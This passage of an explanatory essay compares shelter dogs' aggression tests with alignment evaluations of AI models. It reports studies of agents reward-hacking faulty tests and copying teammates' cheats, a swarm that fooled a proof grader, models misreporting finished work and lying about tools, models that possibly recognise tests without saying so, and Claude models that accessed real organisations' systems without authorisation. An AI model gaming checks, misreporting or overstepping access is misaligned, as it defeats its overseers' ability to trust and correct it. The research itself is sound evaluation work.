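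The obvious remedy for dogs is a more natural setting, such as a foster home, and the equivalent for models is a more realistic simulation. UK AISI extended Petri to imitate a coding assistant inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than with Petri alone. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage in simulated research work at an AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell these simulations from real use, and whether they tended to try to.

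However, a model that voices less suspicion of being tested may still recognize tests just as often without saying so. Developers can go further and replay real conversations, as in deployment simulation, but even these keep traces of their origin. When Li and colleagues had a model rewrite up to the last nine messages of a real conversation, judges' ratings still depended on which model had written the original. Foster homes avoid this problem because they are real homes.

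Assessors can also replace the stand-ins with real stimuli. Barnard and colleagues used real dogs, but only calm ones at a safe distance, and no shelter would use a real toddler. The more dangerous the behaviour, the less an assessor can use real stimuli to test for it, and this is also true of tests on AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In these unusually realistic tests, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations outside the test.

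As a partial solution, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knows the scene is fake, because models sometimes say this in real use too. This makes failures more informative, but a test that finds no bad behaviour is no more trustworthy than before.

Longer observation helps with dogs because they settle. After some days, a frightened dog may relax, and an inhibited one may start to behave as it does when it feels at home. A model that starts each test afresh doesn't settle in this way. A longer test gives it more chances to misbehave, but also more chances to notice signs of a test, such as files with little in them or a user who never makes a typing error. The developer could instead watch the model after release, when the users are real and the setting is as natural as it can be, but any misbehaviour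 could then cause real harm.

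## The situations that trigger aggression

Many dogs that bite do so only in certain situations, such as when somebody reaches for their food or a stranger comes to the door. An assessor who knows a dog's triggers can tell the owner what to avoid and test the dog in similar situations. An overall pass or fail doesn't give the assessor enough information to do either.

### Five common triggers

Most evidence on triggers comes from owners' reports. *Aggressiveness as a latent personality trait of domestic dogs* (Goold and Newberry, 2017) instead used staff records on 4,743 dogs at Battersea Dogs and Cats Home, a British charity. Staff noted how each dog behaved in 11 situations, about ten times per situation. For an average dog, the chance of growling, snapping or baring its teeth at a person at least once ranged from about 5% when people approached or passed its kennel to under 1% when they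 came near its toys. The true figures may be higher, because only 52% of 93 staff recognised aggression towards people in a test video.

Dogs may also guard food and chews. In *Assessment of owner-directed aggressive behavioural tendencies of dogs*, Bálint, Rieger and colleagues (2017) asked Hungarian owners to take a bone from their dogs. Each owner patted the dog with an artificial hand while it chewed, reached for the bone and finally pulled on a string tied to it. About two thirds of the 93 dogs held on until the owner tugged, or never let go. These dogs also scored higher than the others on a questionnaire about aggression towards the owner, which covered growling during grooming, although holding on to a bone is not itself aggression.

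Handling seems to become a more important trigger as dogs get older. At Battersea, younger dogs were most often aggressive towards people in the kennel or towards strangers, while dogs over six were most often aggressive when staff handled them. Goold and Newberry suggest pain as a possible reason. In *Risk factors associated with stranger-directed aggression in domestic dogs*, Flint, Coe and colleagues (2017) found that severe aggression towards strangers was more common in dogs with health problems. This is consistent with pain as a cause, although not all health problems are painful.

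Flint and colleagues also found a strong link between fear of strangers and aggression towards them. According to research cited in *Influence of Sex of Stranger on Responses of Shelter Dogs*, dogs are generally more uneasy with unfamiliar men than with unfamiliar women, so a shelter whose testers are all women may miss some dogs that would growl at a man.

Children were the victims in 15 of the 87 Italian cases of aggression towards people in *A Retrospective Analysis of Dog–Dog and Dog–Human Cases of Aggression*. Children often move suddenly, which is a common trigger. In *Factors associated with behavioral euthanasia in pet dogs*, 476 owners picked the circumstances that had led to their dog's aggression from a list of 15. The top two were a stranger approaching the dog on a leash (9.3%) and a person moving quickly or erratically (8.8%). These must be shares of all the picks, not shares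 of owners as the paper presents them, because owners picked about five circumstances each. On that reading, nearly half of the owners picked each of the top two.

Aggression towards other dogs is more common than aggression towards people. In *Inter-dog aggression in a UK owner survey* (2013), 22% of owners reported it towards unfamiliar dogs and 8% towards dogs in the same household. Aggression towards dogs and aggression towards people may also have different causes. In the Italian cases, 90% of the dogs reported for aggression towards other dogs had started the attack, usually in a public place, whereas 62% of those reported for aggression towards people had been defending themselves.

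### Does a dog have one level of aggressiveness?

Rachel Casey and her colleagues at the University of Bristol asked the owners of 3,897 dogs about aggression in three situations. About 7% of the dogs barked, lunged, growled or bit when people came to the house, 5% did so when they met people on walks, and 3% did so towards family members. The National Canine Research Council attributes the survey's low rates partly to self-selection. According to the University of Bristol's *How common is aggression in UK dogs?*, most of the aggressive dogs behaved this way in only one of the three situations, and the risk factors for aggression towards family members differed from those for aggression towards strangers. In Scientific American's *This Dog Bite "Fact" Could Get You In Trouble*, Casey says aggression is not "a fixed characteristic".

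A single score doesn't show which situations trigger a dog's aggression. Suppose one dog fails two items of Assess-a-Pet by growling over its food and over a pig's ear, and another fails two by growling at a stranger and at an unfamiliar dog. Both have a score of two, but the first is a risk to a child who crawls near its bowl and the second is a risk to a visitor, so their owners need different advice.

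However, Casey's result does not rule out a general tendency, because uncommon behaviours seldom occur in the same dog even when they are closely related. Suppose 7% of dogs are aggressive to visitors, 5% are aggressive on walks, and half of the dogs that are aggressive on walks are also aggressive to visitors. Among dogs that are not aggressive on walks, under 5% are aggressive to visitors, so the two behaviours are closely related. Yet 74% of the aggressive dogs are aggressive in only one of the two situations.

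In her doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and prediction of agonistic behaviour in the domestic dog*, Schoening (2006) kept the situations separate instead of adding them up. Her test had 39 items, ten of them in the dog's home. She used cluster analysis, which groups items that dogs react to in similar ways, and found nine groups of releasing stimuli (things that set off aggression).

| Where | Groups of releasing stimuli |
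|---|---|
| Test arena | Accidental contact, threats from people, noise, other dogs, play, strange people |
| Dog's home | Threats, manipulation, friendly people |

She then compared each group with the dogs' histories, which included bites by 85 of them. Dogs that reacted aggressively to other dogs in the test were more likely to have bitten a dog, and those that reacted aggressively to threats or during play were more likely to have bitten a person. In her summary, she reports no such link for the test items involving strangers, which a shelter might well have relied on.

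If this pattern is real, a total score would hide the most useful information. But the bites came before the test, so Schoening says only that these reactions might predict future bites. With nine groups and two kinds of victim, there are also 18 possible comparisons, and about one would be statistically significant by chance.

There is also evidence that aggression is linked to how strongly a dog reacts to stimuli in general. Arata, Takeuchi and colleagues (2014), in *"Reactivity to Stimuli" Is a Temperamental Factor Contributing to Canine Aggression*, surveyed the owners of 5,610 insured dogs in Japan and scored how strongly each dog reacted to moving hands, clattering dishes and a ringing phone. More reactive dogs were more aggressive towards their owners in 13 of the 14 breeds analysed, towards strangers in nine, towards children in eight and towards other dogs in five.

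These links are fairly weak. Even with other traits included, the statistical models explained at most 22% of the variation in any kind of aggression. Each dog's owner rated both its reactivity and its aggression, so part of the links could come from owners who tend to give high scores for everything.

Goold and Newberry's records, which do not depend on owners, support the same conclusion. Consistent differences between dogs accounted for about 48% of the variation in aggression towards people and 30% of the variation in aggression towards other dogs. The two tendencies were only weakly correlated (0.26), so one score should not cover both. Even a separate score for aggression towards people is harder to interpret without the dog's age, because the same score is more likely to reflect trouble with strangers in a young dog and trouble with handling in an old one.

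Dogs with severe problems may have more triggers than the dogs in Casey's study. In the euthanasia study, owners picked 5.12 circumstances on average, and 12.6% picked just one. *An Assessment of Scientific Evidence Relating to the Effect of Early Experience* cites a study in which dogs with other behaviour problems around their family were about six times as likely to be aggressive towards strangers.

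Even if dogs have a general tendency towards aggression, a test may not measure it. Gobbo and Zupan (2020), in *Dogs' Sociability, Owners' Neuroticism and Attachment Style to Pets*, gave 40 dogs nine tasks and scored them on several traits. Dogs with a history of aggression towards people were less sociable in the test than dogs without one, but the aggressiveness score did not distinguish the two groups. With only 13 or 14 dogs per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

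The two views are compatible. A general tendency can raise a dog's risk in every situation, while the situation still largely determines whether it growls. Shelters should therefore report results by situation, especially since McGuire's results for adopted dogs differed across five situations at home.

### Several factors at once: 256 fatal attacks

*Co-occurrence of potentially preventable factors in 256 dog bite–related fatalities* (Patronek, Sacks and colleagues, 2013) examined deaths in the United States from 2000 to 2009, mainly through interviews with detectives and animal control officers. Such deaths are rare, at about 26 a year among 69 million dogs. The researchers looked for seven factors that people might have prevented.

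| Factor | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| No able-bodied person present to intervene | 87.1% |
| Victim did not know the dog well | 85.2% |
| Owner had not neutered the dog | 84.4% |
| Victim less able to interact safely with a dog, for example because of age | 77.4% |
| Owner kept the dog isolated from normal contact with people | 76.2% |
| Owner had mismanaged the dog before, for example by letting it roam | 37.5% |
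| Owner had abused or neglected the dog | 21.1% |

At least four of the seven factors were present in 206 deaths (80.5%). In one case, a two-year-old wandered over to a chained dog. Its owner had kept it for 12 years, on a chain in the yard in summer and in the basement in winter. Patronek and colleagues argue that a dog with so little experience of people is likely to fear a child, and that a frightened dog on a chain can't retreat.

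This explanation is plausible, but the study has no comparison group, so it does not show how often the same factors occur around dogs that never kill anyone. The neutering figure, for example, would not link neutering to the deaths if owners of similar dogs also left 84% of them unneutered. Patronek and colleagues make one rough comparison. More than one dog was at or near the scene in 82% of the deaths, whereas 38% of American households with dogs have more than one. But a dog near the scene could belong to a neighbour, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

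If the seven factors occurred independently at the rates in the table, about 87% of the deaths would involve four or more of them, which is higher than the 80.5% reported. The study therefore provides no evidence that the factors cluster in fatal attacks. They might still reinforce one another, but researchers would need data on dogs not involved in fatal attacks to find out.

Some of the factors may not trigger aggression. The absence of an able-bodied person, for example, may not affect whether a dog bites, but it makes a bite more likely to kill because nobody can pull the dog away. Even if all the factors raised the risk of a death, they would predict one poorly. If four or more factors were present for a million American dogs, there would be about one death a year for every 49,000 of them.

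### Reasoning about a situation nobody has tested

An assessor can't test every situation a dog will meet, but can look for what its known triggers have in common. Suppose a dog growls at joggers, at a courier who hurries up the path and at a boy who runs past. All of them are strangers and move fast. To find out which matters, the assessor can ask an unfamiliar adult to walk past the dog and then run past it, and ask the owner to do the same. If the dog growls at anybody who runs, a toddler in its own family may well be a trigger, even if the dog has never met a toddler before. If it growls at strangers whether they walk or run, an elderly visitor is the more likely trigger.

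Some factors matter only in combination. A dog may tolerate both strangers and leashes, but growl at a stranger when a leash stops it from moving away. Ten factors, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a shelter to test.

Pairs are more manageable. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both present, only the first, only the second, or neither), which makes 180 settings in total. A single test covers 45 of them, one for each pair, and six well-chosen tests cover all 180. In the table below, the letters A to J stand for the ten factors.

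| Test | Factors present |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each factor is present in a different set of three tests. Any two factors therefore occur together in at least one test, and each also occurs without the other.

This plan has drawbacks when used on dogs. Six factors at once may overwhelm a dog that would cope with any two, and if it growls, the assessor needs more tests to find out why. If a combination makes the dog growl only one time in five, a single trial will miss it 80% of the time. The plan also guarantees coverage only of pairs. Its six tests can cover at most 720 of the 960 possible settings of three factors, which matters if serious attacks need three or four factors at once, as Patronek's cases suggest but do not prove.

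An AI developer could run all 1,024 combinations 100 times each, but choosing the ten factors is harder. If the developer leaves out the one that matters, more repetitions won't reveal its effect, so the risk from omitted factors needs a separate estimate.

### What makes AI agents cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, looked for triggers of reward hacking (cheating to pass an automated check) by changing one feature of a situation at a time. Vaid gave AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code that special-cased the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

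Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read their teammates' code submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated.

The teammate's cheat does not explain the whole increase. The team instructions also included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents with no teammates' work to look at, 44% of them cheated. A later experiment measured the effect of seeing a cheat more fairly, because it varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

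| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

One accepted cheat was therefore a strong trigger for all three of these OpenAI models. It did not trigger Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view.

Vaid then examined which part of the record mattered. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. So approval encourages cheating, but just seeing a method that works may too.

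Combinations mattered here too. In one experiment, an honest teammate posted a warning about the faulty test. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". A developer who had tested the warning only with unlabelled records would have considered it a good safeguard.

About 80% of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The effect also varied between problems. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

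A similar episode occurred in a less controlled setting. The technology site tbreak describes *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), in which 100 agents worked on proofs and shared a library of knowledge. They had solved 37 problems legitimately when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get fake proofs accepted for the remaining 34 problems. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by checking the fake proofs or warning others, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Like the study of fatal attacks, this case has no comparison group, so it can't show how many agents would have cheated without the library.

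### How well researchers know the triggers, and how long they last

Dogs' triggers are better catalogued than those of AI models. Surveys and records from several countries produce much the same short list, most of it explained by fear, pain and competition over food. AI developers have no comparable list, and anyone compiling one could easily miss a trigger such as a sentence about which code is accepted. But Vaid's evidence about causes is stronger than most of the evidence on dogs. Most of the dog studies only find that two things tend to occur together, while each of Vaid's experiments could give dozens of fresh agents the same problems and change one detail.

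A dog's triggers can change as it ages, falls ill or has new experiences. Schoening observed four litters of Rhodesian Ridgebacks at four to eight weeks of age and tested the same dogs as adults. The puppies' behavior with their littermates did not predict how they reacted to conflict later, so an early result may not last.

A model does not age in this way, but its developer may replace it within months, and the new version may have different triggers. For example, the note about a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but had little effect on Fable 5.1. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, the reverse of Vaid's own ranking of the two companies' models. The two studies used different versions and different tasks, and either difference could explain the reversal. Developers should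 therefore retest every known trigger on each new version. If a trigger no longer works, they should try variations of it, because the new version may have learned to handle only the familiar form.

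## Reported history and earlier records

The quickest way to find out what triggers a dog's aggression is to ask somebody who has lived with it. Patronek and Bradley want shelters to make more use of what previous owners know. The National Canine Research Council recommends behavioural histories and checks on reported incidents, among other measures, in place of formal tests. But owners can be mistaken or dishonest, and they can only describe how the dog behaved in the home it is leaving.

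### Forms, interviews and graded bites

Shelters take a history on a form or in an interview when an owner gives up a dog. *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles*, by Betty McGuire and her colleagues at Cornell University, describes the four-page form used by the Tompkins County SPCA, a shelter in Ithaca, New York. Owners select why they are giving up the dog from a list that includes "behavioral problems". They report what the dog does in nine situations, such as when somebody goes near its food bowl. They also report whether it has ever snarled, growled, snapped, nipped or bitten hard enough to break the skin, and in what circumstances. Bollen and Horowitz's shelter asked open-ended questions instead, according to the National Canine Research Council. Such questions give owners more room to explain but make it easier to leave things out.

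Separating nips from bites that break the skin grades severity only crudely, and many trainers use a finer scale devised by the veterinarian Ian Dunbar. Level 1 is a snap that does not touch the skin, and level 2 is a bite that touches the skin without puncturing it. Levels 3 and 4 are single bites with shallow and deep punctures, level 5 is an attack with several deep bites, and level 6 is a fatal attack.

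Recording how severely a dog guards is useful because mild and severe cases turn out differently. In nearly five years of records from the Tompkins shelter, adopters returned 40% of the dogs that had lunged, snapped or bitten when tested for guarding. They returned milder guarders about as often as dogs that had not guarded (18.2% and 17.5%).

### The C-BARQ

The best-known structured history is the Canine Behavioral Assessment and Research Questionnaire (C-BARQ), which Yuying Hsu and James Serpell published in 2003. Bennett and colleagues used it to decide which pets in their study counted as aggressive. In the current version, owners answer 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 4. The questions cover how the dog has recently reacted in particular situations, rather than whether it is aggressive.

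Serpell's *C-BARQ(101) scoring method* groups the questions into 14 scales. Each scale is a statistical factor, meaning a group of questions that owners tend to answer in similar ways. Four scales cover aggression, one each for strangers, people in the dog's household, unfamiliar dogs and other dogs in the home ("dog rivalry"). The other ten measure fears, excitability, trainability and similar traits. *Aggression toward Familiar People, Strangers, and Conspecifics in Gonadectomized and Intact Dogs* counts 26 questions about aggression, ten of them about strangers.

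A dog's score on a scale is the average of the answers on that scale, which can hide a dangerous trigger. Suppose a dog tries to bite anyone who comes to the door (scored 4) but is calm in nine other situations with strangers (scored 0 in each). Its average is 0.4, lower than the 1.0 of a dog that is slightly tense in all ten. A shelter should therefore read the individual answers as well as the scores.

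The C-BARQ is hard to validate because there is nothing better to check it against. *Validation of the shortened version of the Canine Behavioral Assessment and Research* explains that researchers turned to questionnaires partly because an observer or an unfamiliar room can change how a dog behaves. Behaviour problems also have no accepted "gold standard", according to *Final Testing, Completion and Publication of the Behavioral Assessment and Research Questionnaire*, a grant abstract from the AKC Canine Health Foundation. Validation has therefore meant showing that the scores agree with other imperfect evidence. According to Serpell's scoring sheet, six of the 14 scales have not been formally validated, including dog rivalry but not the other three aggression scales.

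For shelters, Serpell's group cut the questionnaire to 42 questions, which an owner can answer in under ten minutes. Scores on the short version correlate highly with scores on the long one, but Serpell does not recommend the short version for research unless time is limited. In a 2014 study by Duffy, Kruger and Serpell, scores on the short version differed between dogs that shelters later adopted out and dogs that they killed. According to Maddie's Fund (2014), owners' answers about aggression towards strangers, chewing and urination also correlated with the dogs' behaviour in their next homes.

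Shelter staff can also fill in a version of the questionnaire for dogs that arrive without an owner. In a 2025 study by Gilchrist and colleagues, which the ASPCA's *Shelter C-BARQ Evaluation Research* summarises, staff at 11 shelters answered 37 questions about 445 dogs. The researchers used half of the data to sort the questions into groups and the other half to check the grouping. They kept 24 questions, only three of them about aggression towards people. This validation shows that the questions belong together, but not that the answers predict behaviour in a home. Few of the dogs had shown extreme or dangerous behaviour, so the study also provides little evidence about the cases that worry shelters most.

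### Do owners hide aggression?

A shelter may kill a dog whose owner admits it bites, which gives owners a reason to keep quiet. Segurson, Serpell and Hart tested this in 2005 with 54 owners who were giving up dogs. They told some owners their answers were confidential and others that the shelter would see them. Owners in the confidential group reported more aggression towards themselves and more fear of strangers, which suggests the others held back.

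A larger study did not find the same effect. In *Relinquishing Owners Underestimate Their Dog's Behavioral Problems* (Powell, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), three shelters in California, Colorado and Missouri gave the short C-BARQ to 443 owners. Each owner randomly received a form stating that shelter staff might use the answers, a form stating that staff would not see them, or a form that did not mention their use. Owners sealed the forms in envelopes addressed to the university. Scores were similar in all three groups on every scale. The results may differ because the 2005 study interviewed owners face to face, and admitting that a dog has bitten may be harder in person than on paper.

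The larger study is stronger evidence, but it does not prove that owners are honest. Some may not have read or believed the statement, in which case all three groups would have withheld information equally. Owners with the most to hide may have declined to take part. The study also excluded anyone who had brought a dog in to be euthanized.

Powell and colleagues then used the same forms to examine whether owners recognise bad behaviour. Before completing the C-BARQ, each owner had answered a direct question about whether they were having problems with the dog's behaviour. The researchers matched 427 of the surrendered dogs by breed and sex with pets whose owners had filled in the C-BARQ online.

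| | Surrendered dogs | Matched pets |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 69.3% | 34.5% |
| Minor problems | 23.7% | 41.1% |
| Moderate problems | 5.9% | 19.5% |
| Serious problems | 1.2% | 4.9% |

Although this evidence suggests that the surrendered dogs were much better behaved, they scored worse on most C-BARQ scales, including aggression towards strangers, owners and other dogs. Believing that their answers were confidential made no difference to how owners answered the direct question either (p = 0.97). Powell and colleagues suggest that many of these owners did not know what counts as a behaviour problem.

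The comparison group may explain much of the gap. People who fill in a long questionnaire about their dog for no reward are probably unusually interested in its behaviour, and may call something a problem that other owners would ignore. Owners' labels can differ greatly from what their dogs do. In Marder's study, 28 of the adopted dogs guarded food, but none of the owners called their dog food-aggressive. Powell and colleagues also had no independent record of what the dogs did, so their conclusion that the C-BARQ gives shelters "reliable and accurate information" goes further than their data. Serpell, who created the C-BARQ, co-authored all three studies in this dispute. The practical advice is still sound, because a shelter learns more by asking what the dog does when somebody takes its bone than by asking whether it has problems.

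### From one home to the next

An owner, however honest and observant, can describe only how a dog behaved in the old home. Stephen and Ledger (2007) asked owners who were giving up dogs about 20 behaviours, not including guarding, and later compared the answers with how the dogs behaved after adoption. According to *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles*, eight of the 20 reports correlated significantly with the dog's behaviour after two weeks, and six did so after six weeks. Chance alone would produce about one. Most of the significant correlations were between 0.4 and 0.7, so the old owner's report typically accounted for between a sixth and a half of the variation among dogs in those behaviours.

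McGuire and her colleagues filled this gap by directly comparing the dogs' reported history, their results on the shelter's test and their behavior in the new home. The volunteer who routinely calls the Tompkins shelter's adopters found 205 willing to take part, and 139 of them (67.8%) later answered questions, usually five or six weeks after adoption. The shelter had tested all 139 dogs with the modified Assess-a-Pet. The researchers counted a dog as flagged if it stiffened, showed the whites of its eyes, growled, snapped or did anything worse over the food bowl or a chew. By this standard, the test flagged 20 dogs and passed 119.

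Adopters then reported how the dog reacted to a family member in five situations. The table shows how many dogs growled, snarled, snapped or bit in each situation, leaving out dogs whose adopters had never tried it.

| Situation at home | Dogs flagged by the test | Dogs passed by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Taking away a toy, bone or other valued object | 9 of 19 (47%) | 13 of 117 (11%) |
| Taking away food | 6 of 18 (33%) | 3 of 114 (3%) |
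| Retrieving something the dog had taken | 4 of 17 (24%) | 5 of 112 (4%) |
| Approaching while the dog ate | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 118 (2%) |
| Approaching its favourite sleeping place | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 118 (3%) |

Whether a flag was right therefore depends heavily on what happens in the home. In a family that never takes things from the dog, at most about one flagged dog in ten would have growled at anyone in these situations. The test did best for valued objects, which 47% of the dogs that were flagged guarded, compared with 11% of the dogs that passed. The rate among all the dogs was 16%, so a pass lowered the risk by only five percentage points.

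The paper gives this 11% as the test's "false negative rate", but it is the share of dogs that guarded valued objects at home among those that passed the test (13 of 117). The test missed 13 of the 22 dogs that guarded such objects at home, a miss rate of 59%. Three of the four dogs that snapped or bit in this situation had passed.

Only 15% of adopters with flagged dogs called their dog possessive, compared with 18% of those whose dogs had passed. As in Marder's study, the shelter had told adopters of flagged dogs about the guarding and how to manage it, which may have made them less concerned about it. The shelter had also withheld some guarders from adoption, about 9% in an overlapping period.

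Most of the 139 dogs had no usable history. Owners had surrendered 57 of them, and the rest were mainly strays and transfers from other shelters. Of the 57 owners, 51 filled in the form, and 44 completed every part the researchers needed. For these 44 dogs, some parts of the form predicted guarding of valued objects in the new home much better than others.

| What the old owner reported | Guarded at home if yes | Guarded at home if no |
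|---|---|---|
| Behaviour problems were a reason for giving up the dog | 2 of 13 (15%) | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| The dog had growled, snapped or bitten at some time | 5 of 23 (22%) | 2 of 21 (10%) |
| The dog did so over food, toys or chews | 5 of 13 (38%) | 2 of 31 (6%) |

Only the specific question about guarding was a statistically significant predictor, which supports Powell and colleagues' advice to ask about particular situations. It had a positive predictive value of 38% and a negative predictive value of 94%, compared with 47% and 89% for the shelter's test. The study is too small to rank the two, since the 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value is 18% to 65% for the owner's report and 27% to 68% for the test. These owners don't seem to have been hiding much, since they reported guarding in 13 of the 44 dogs, while the test found it in eight.

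A shelter with both sources would use both. The paper reports how many of the 44 dogs each combination of sources identified as guarders, which is enough to calculate their combined performance.

| Shelter's test | Old owner's report | Dogs | Guarded at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | Guards | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Guards | Does not | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| Does not | Guards | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Does not | Does not | 28 | 2 (7%) |

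These rows contain eight guarders, but there are seven in the paper's analysis of the owners' forms, so one dog's status is unclear. The percentages are only suggestive because the numbers are so small, but they are what one would expect if each source adds information. If a shelter flagged every dog that either source identified, it would catch six of the eight guarders instead of the four caught by the test alone, but it would also falsely flag ten of the 36 other dogs instead of four.

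### Replaying a predecessor's conversations

The nearest thing an AI model has to a history is the record of the models that came before it. But a dog that moves to a new home is the same dog with different people around it, whereas a developer who replaces a model changes the model and keeps most of the users and their requests. The record of an earlier model may therefore be better evidence about the users than about the new model's character.

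Deployment simulation uses the record in this way. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series. The method has five steps.

1. The developer draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
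3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions that a grading model will follow for each kind, and counts how often each occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer applies the same instructions to real conversations and compares the rates with the forecast.

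The method simulates a single reply, so it cannot show how a user would have responded or how the conversation would have continued. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

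Agents are harder to simulate, because what they do next depends on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. In a separate trial on its employees' coding work, OpenAI had another model simulate the software's replies. The simulation was poor when that model had only the conversation. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could also consult the original exchange, a copy of the code from the date of that exchange, a database of past software replies and read-only network services.

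GPT-5.2 rarely took the replayed conversations for tests. When asked to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of these simulations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test, according to OpenAI and the paper. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of traditional alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. A comment under Williams and colleagues' announcement of the study suggests that software errors and unexpectedly changed files make a model suspicious in both real use and simulations.

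### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. OpenAI's existing method is to rerun "challenging prompts", which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). The announcement gives these percentages for GPT-5.4 alone, but they combine all three releases.

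The gap is real but rests on few cases. The simulation was right in five cases where the challenging prompts were not. Three of these concerned extremist content, for which every model had a failure rate of zero on the challenging prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change in either direction. Without these three, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven.

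Forecasting the actual rates proved harder. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, and across 60 forecasts the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others and mostly stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

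That assumption was also the main rival in the study's preregistered test. If the forecast rate for one kind of misbehaviour is *p*, and *K* of *N* real replies turn out to show it, the forecast's loss is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

The simulation's average loss (lower is better) was slightly higher than that of the no-change forecast, which the researchers had expected it to beat (p = 0.66). A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely determine this average. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

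| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it has not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the no-change forecast could not do. It had the higher average loss only because its prediction for made-up facts was far off. The gap would have been much larger if lying about tools had been left out.

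The simulation's largest error was its 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. The no-change forecast, which uses the earlier model's rate, was too low by a factor of about three, so it would have been more accurate for a developer to use than the simulation.

Williams and colleagues traced such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations after its release. If GPT-5.4 misbehaves at a different rate in the replay than it did with those users, the simulated environment must be the cause. A difference between its rates in replays of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations comes from a change in what users ask. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since corrected it. A forecast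 for a later release would show whether the correction worked.

The audit for new misbehaviour has a shorter record. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release if OpenAI had been running it then. This is only one case, identified in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. The same kind of audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000, assuming the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

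### Who reports, and with what interest

An owner who gives up a dog usually wants it to live, and a developer wants to release its model. Both know far more about the case than anyone who relies on their word. The developer's record is much better because it contains stored conversations instead of memories, and anyone with access can count them again. But few people have access. OpenAI's staff chose the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, wrote the grading instructions, used an OpenAI model as the grader and kept the conversations private. A developer decides which of these figures outsiders see, apart from any incidents it must legally report.

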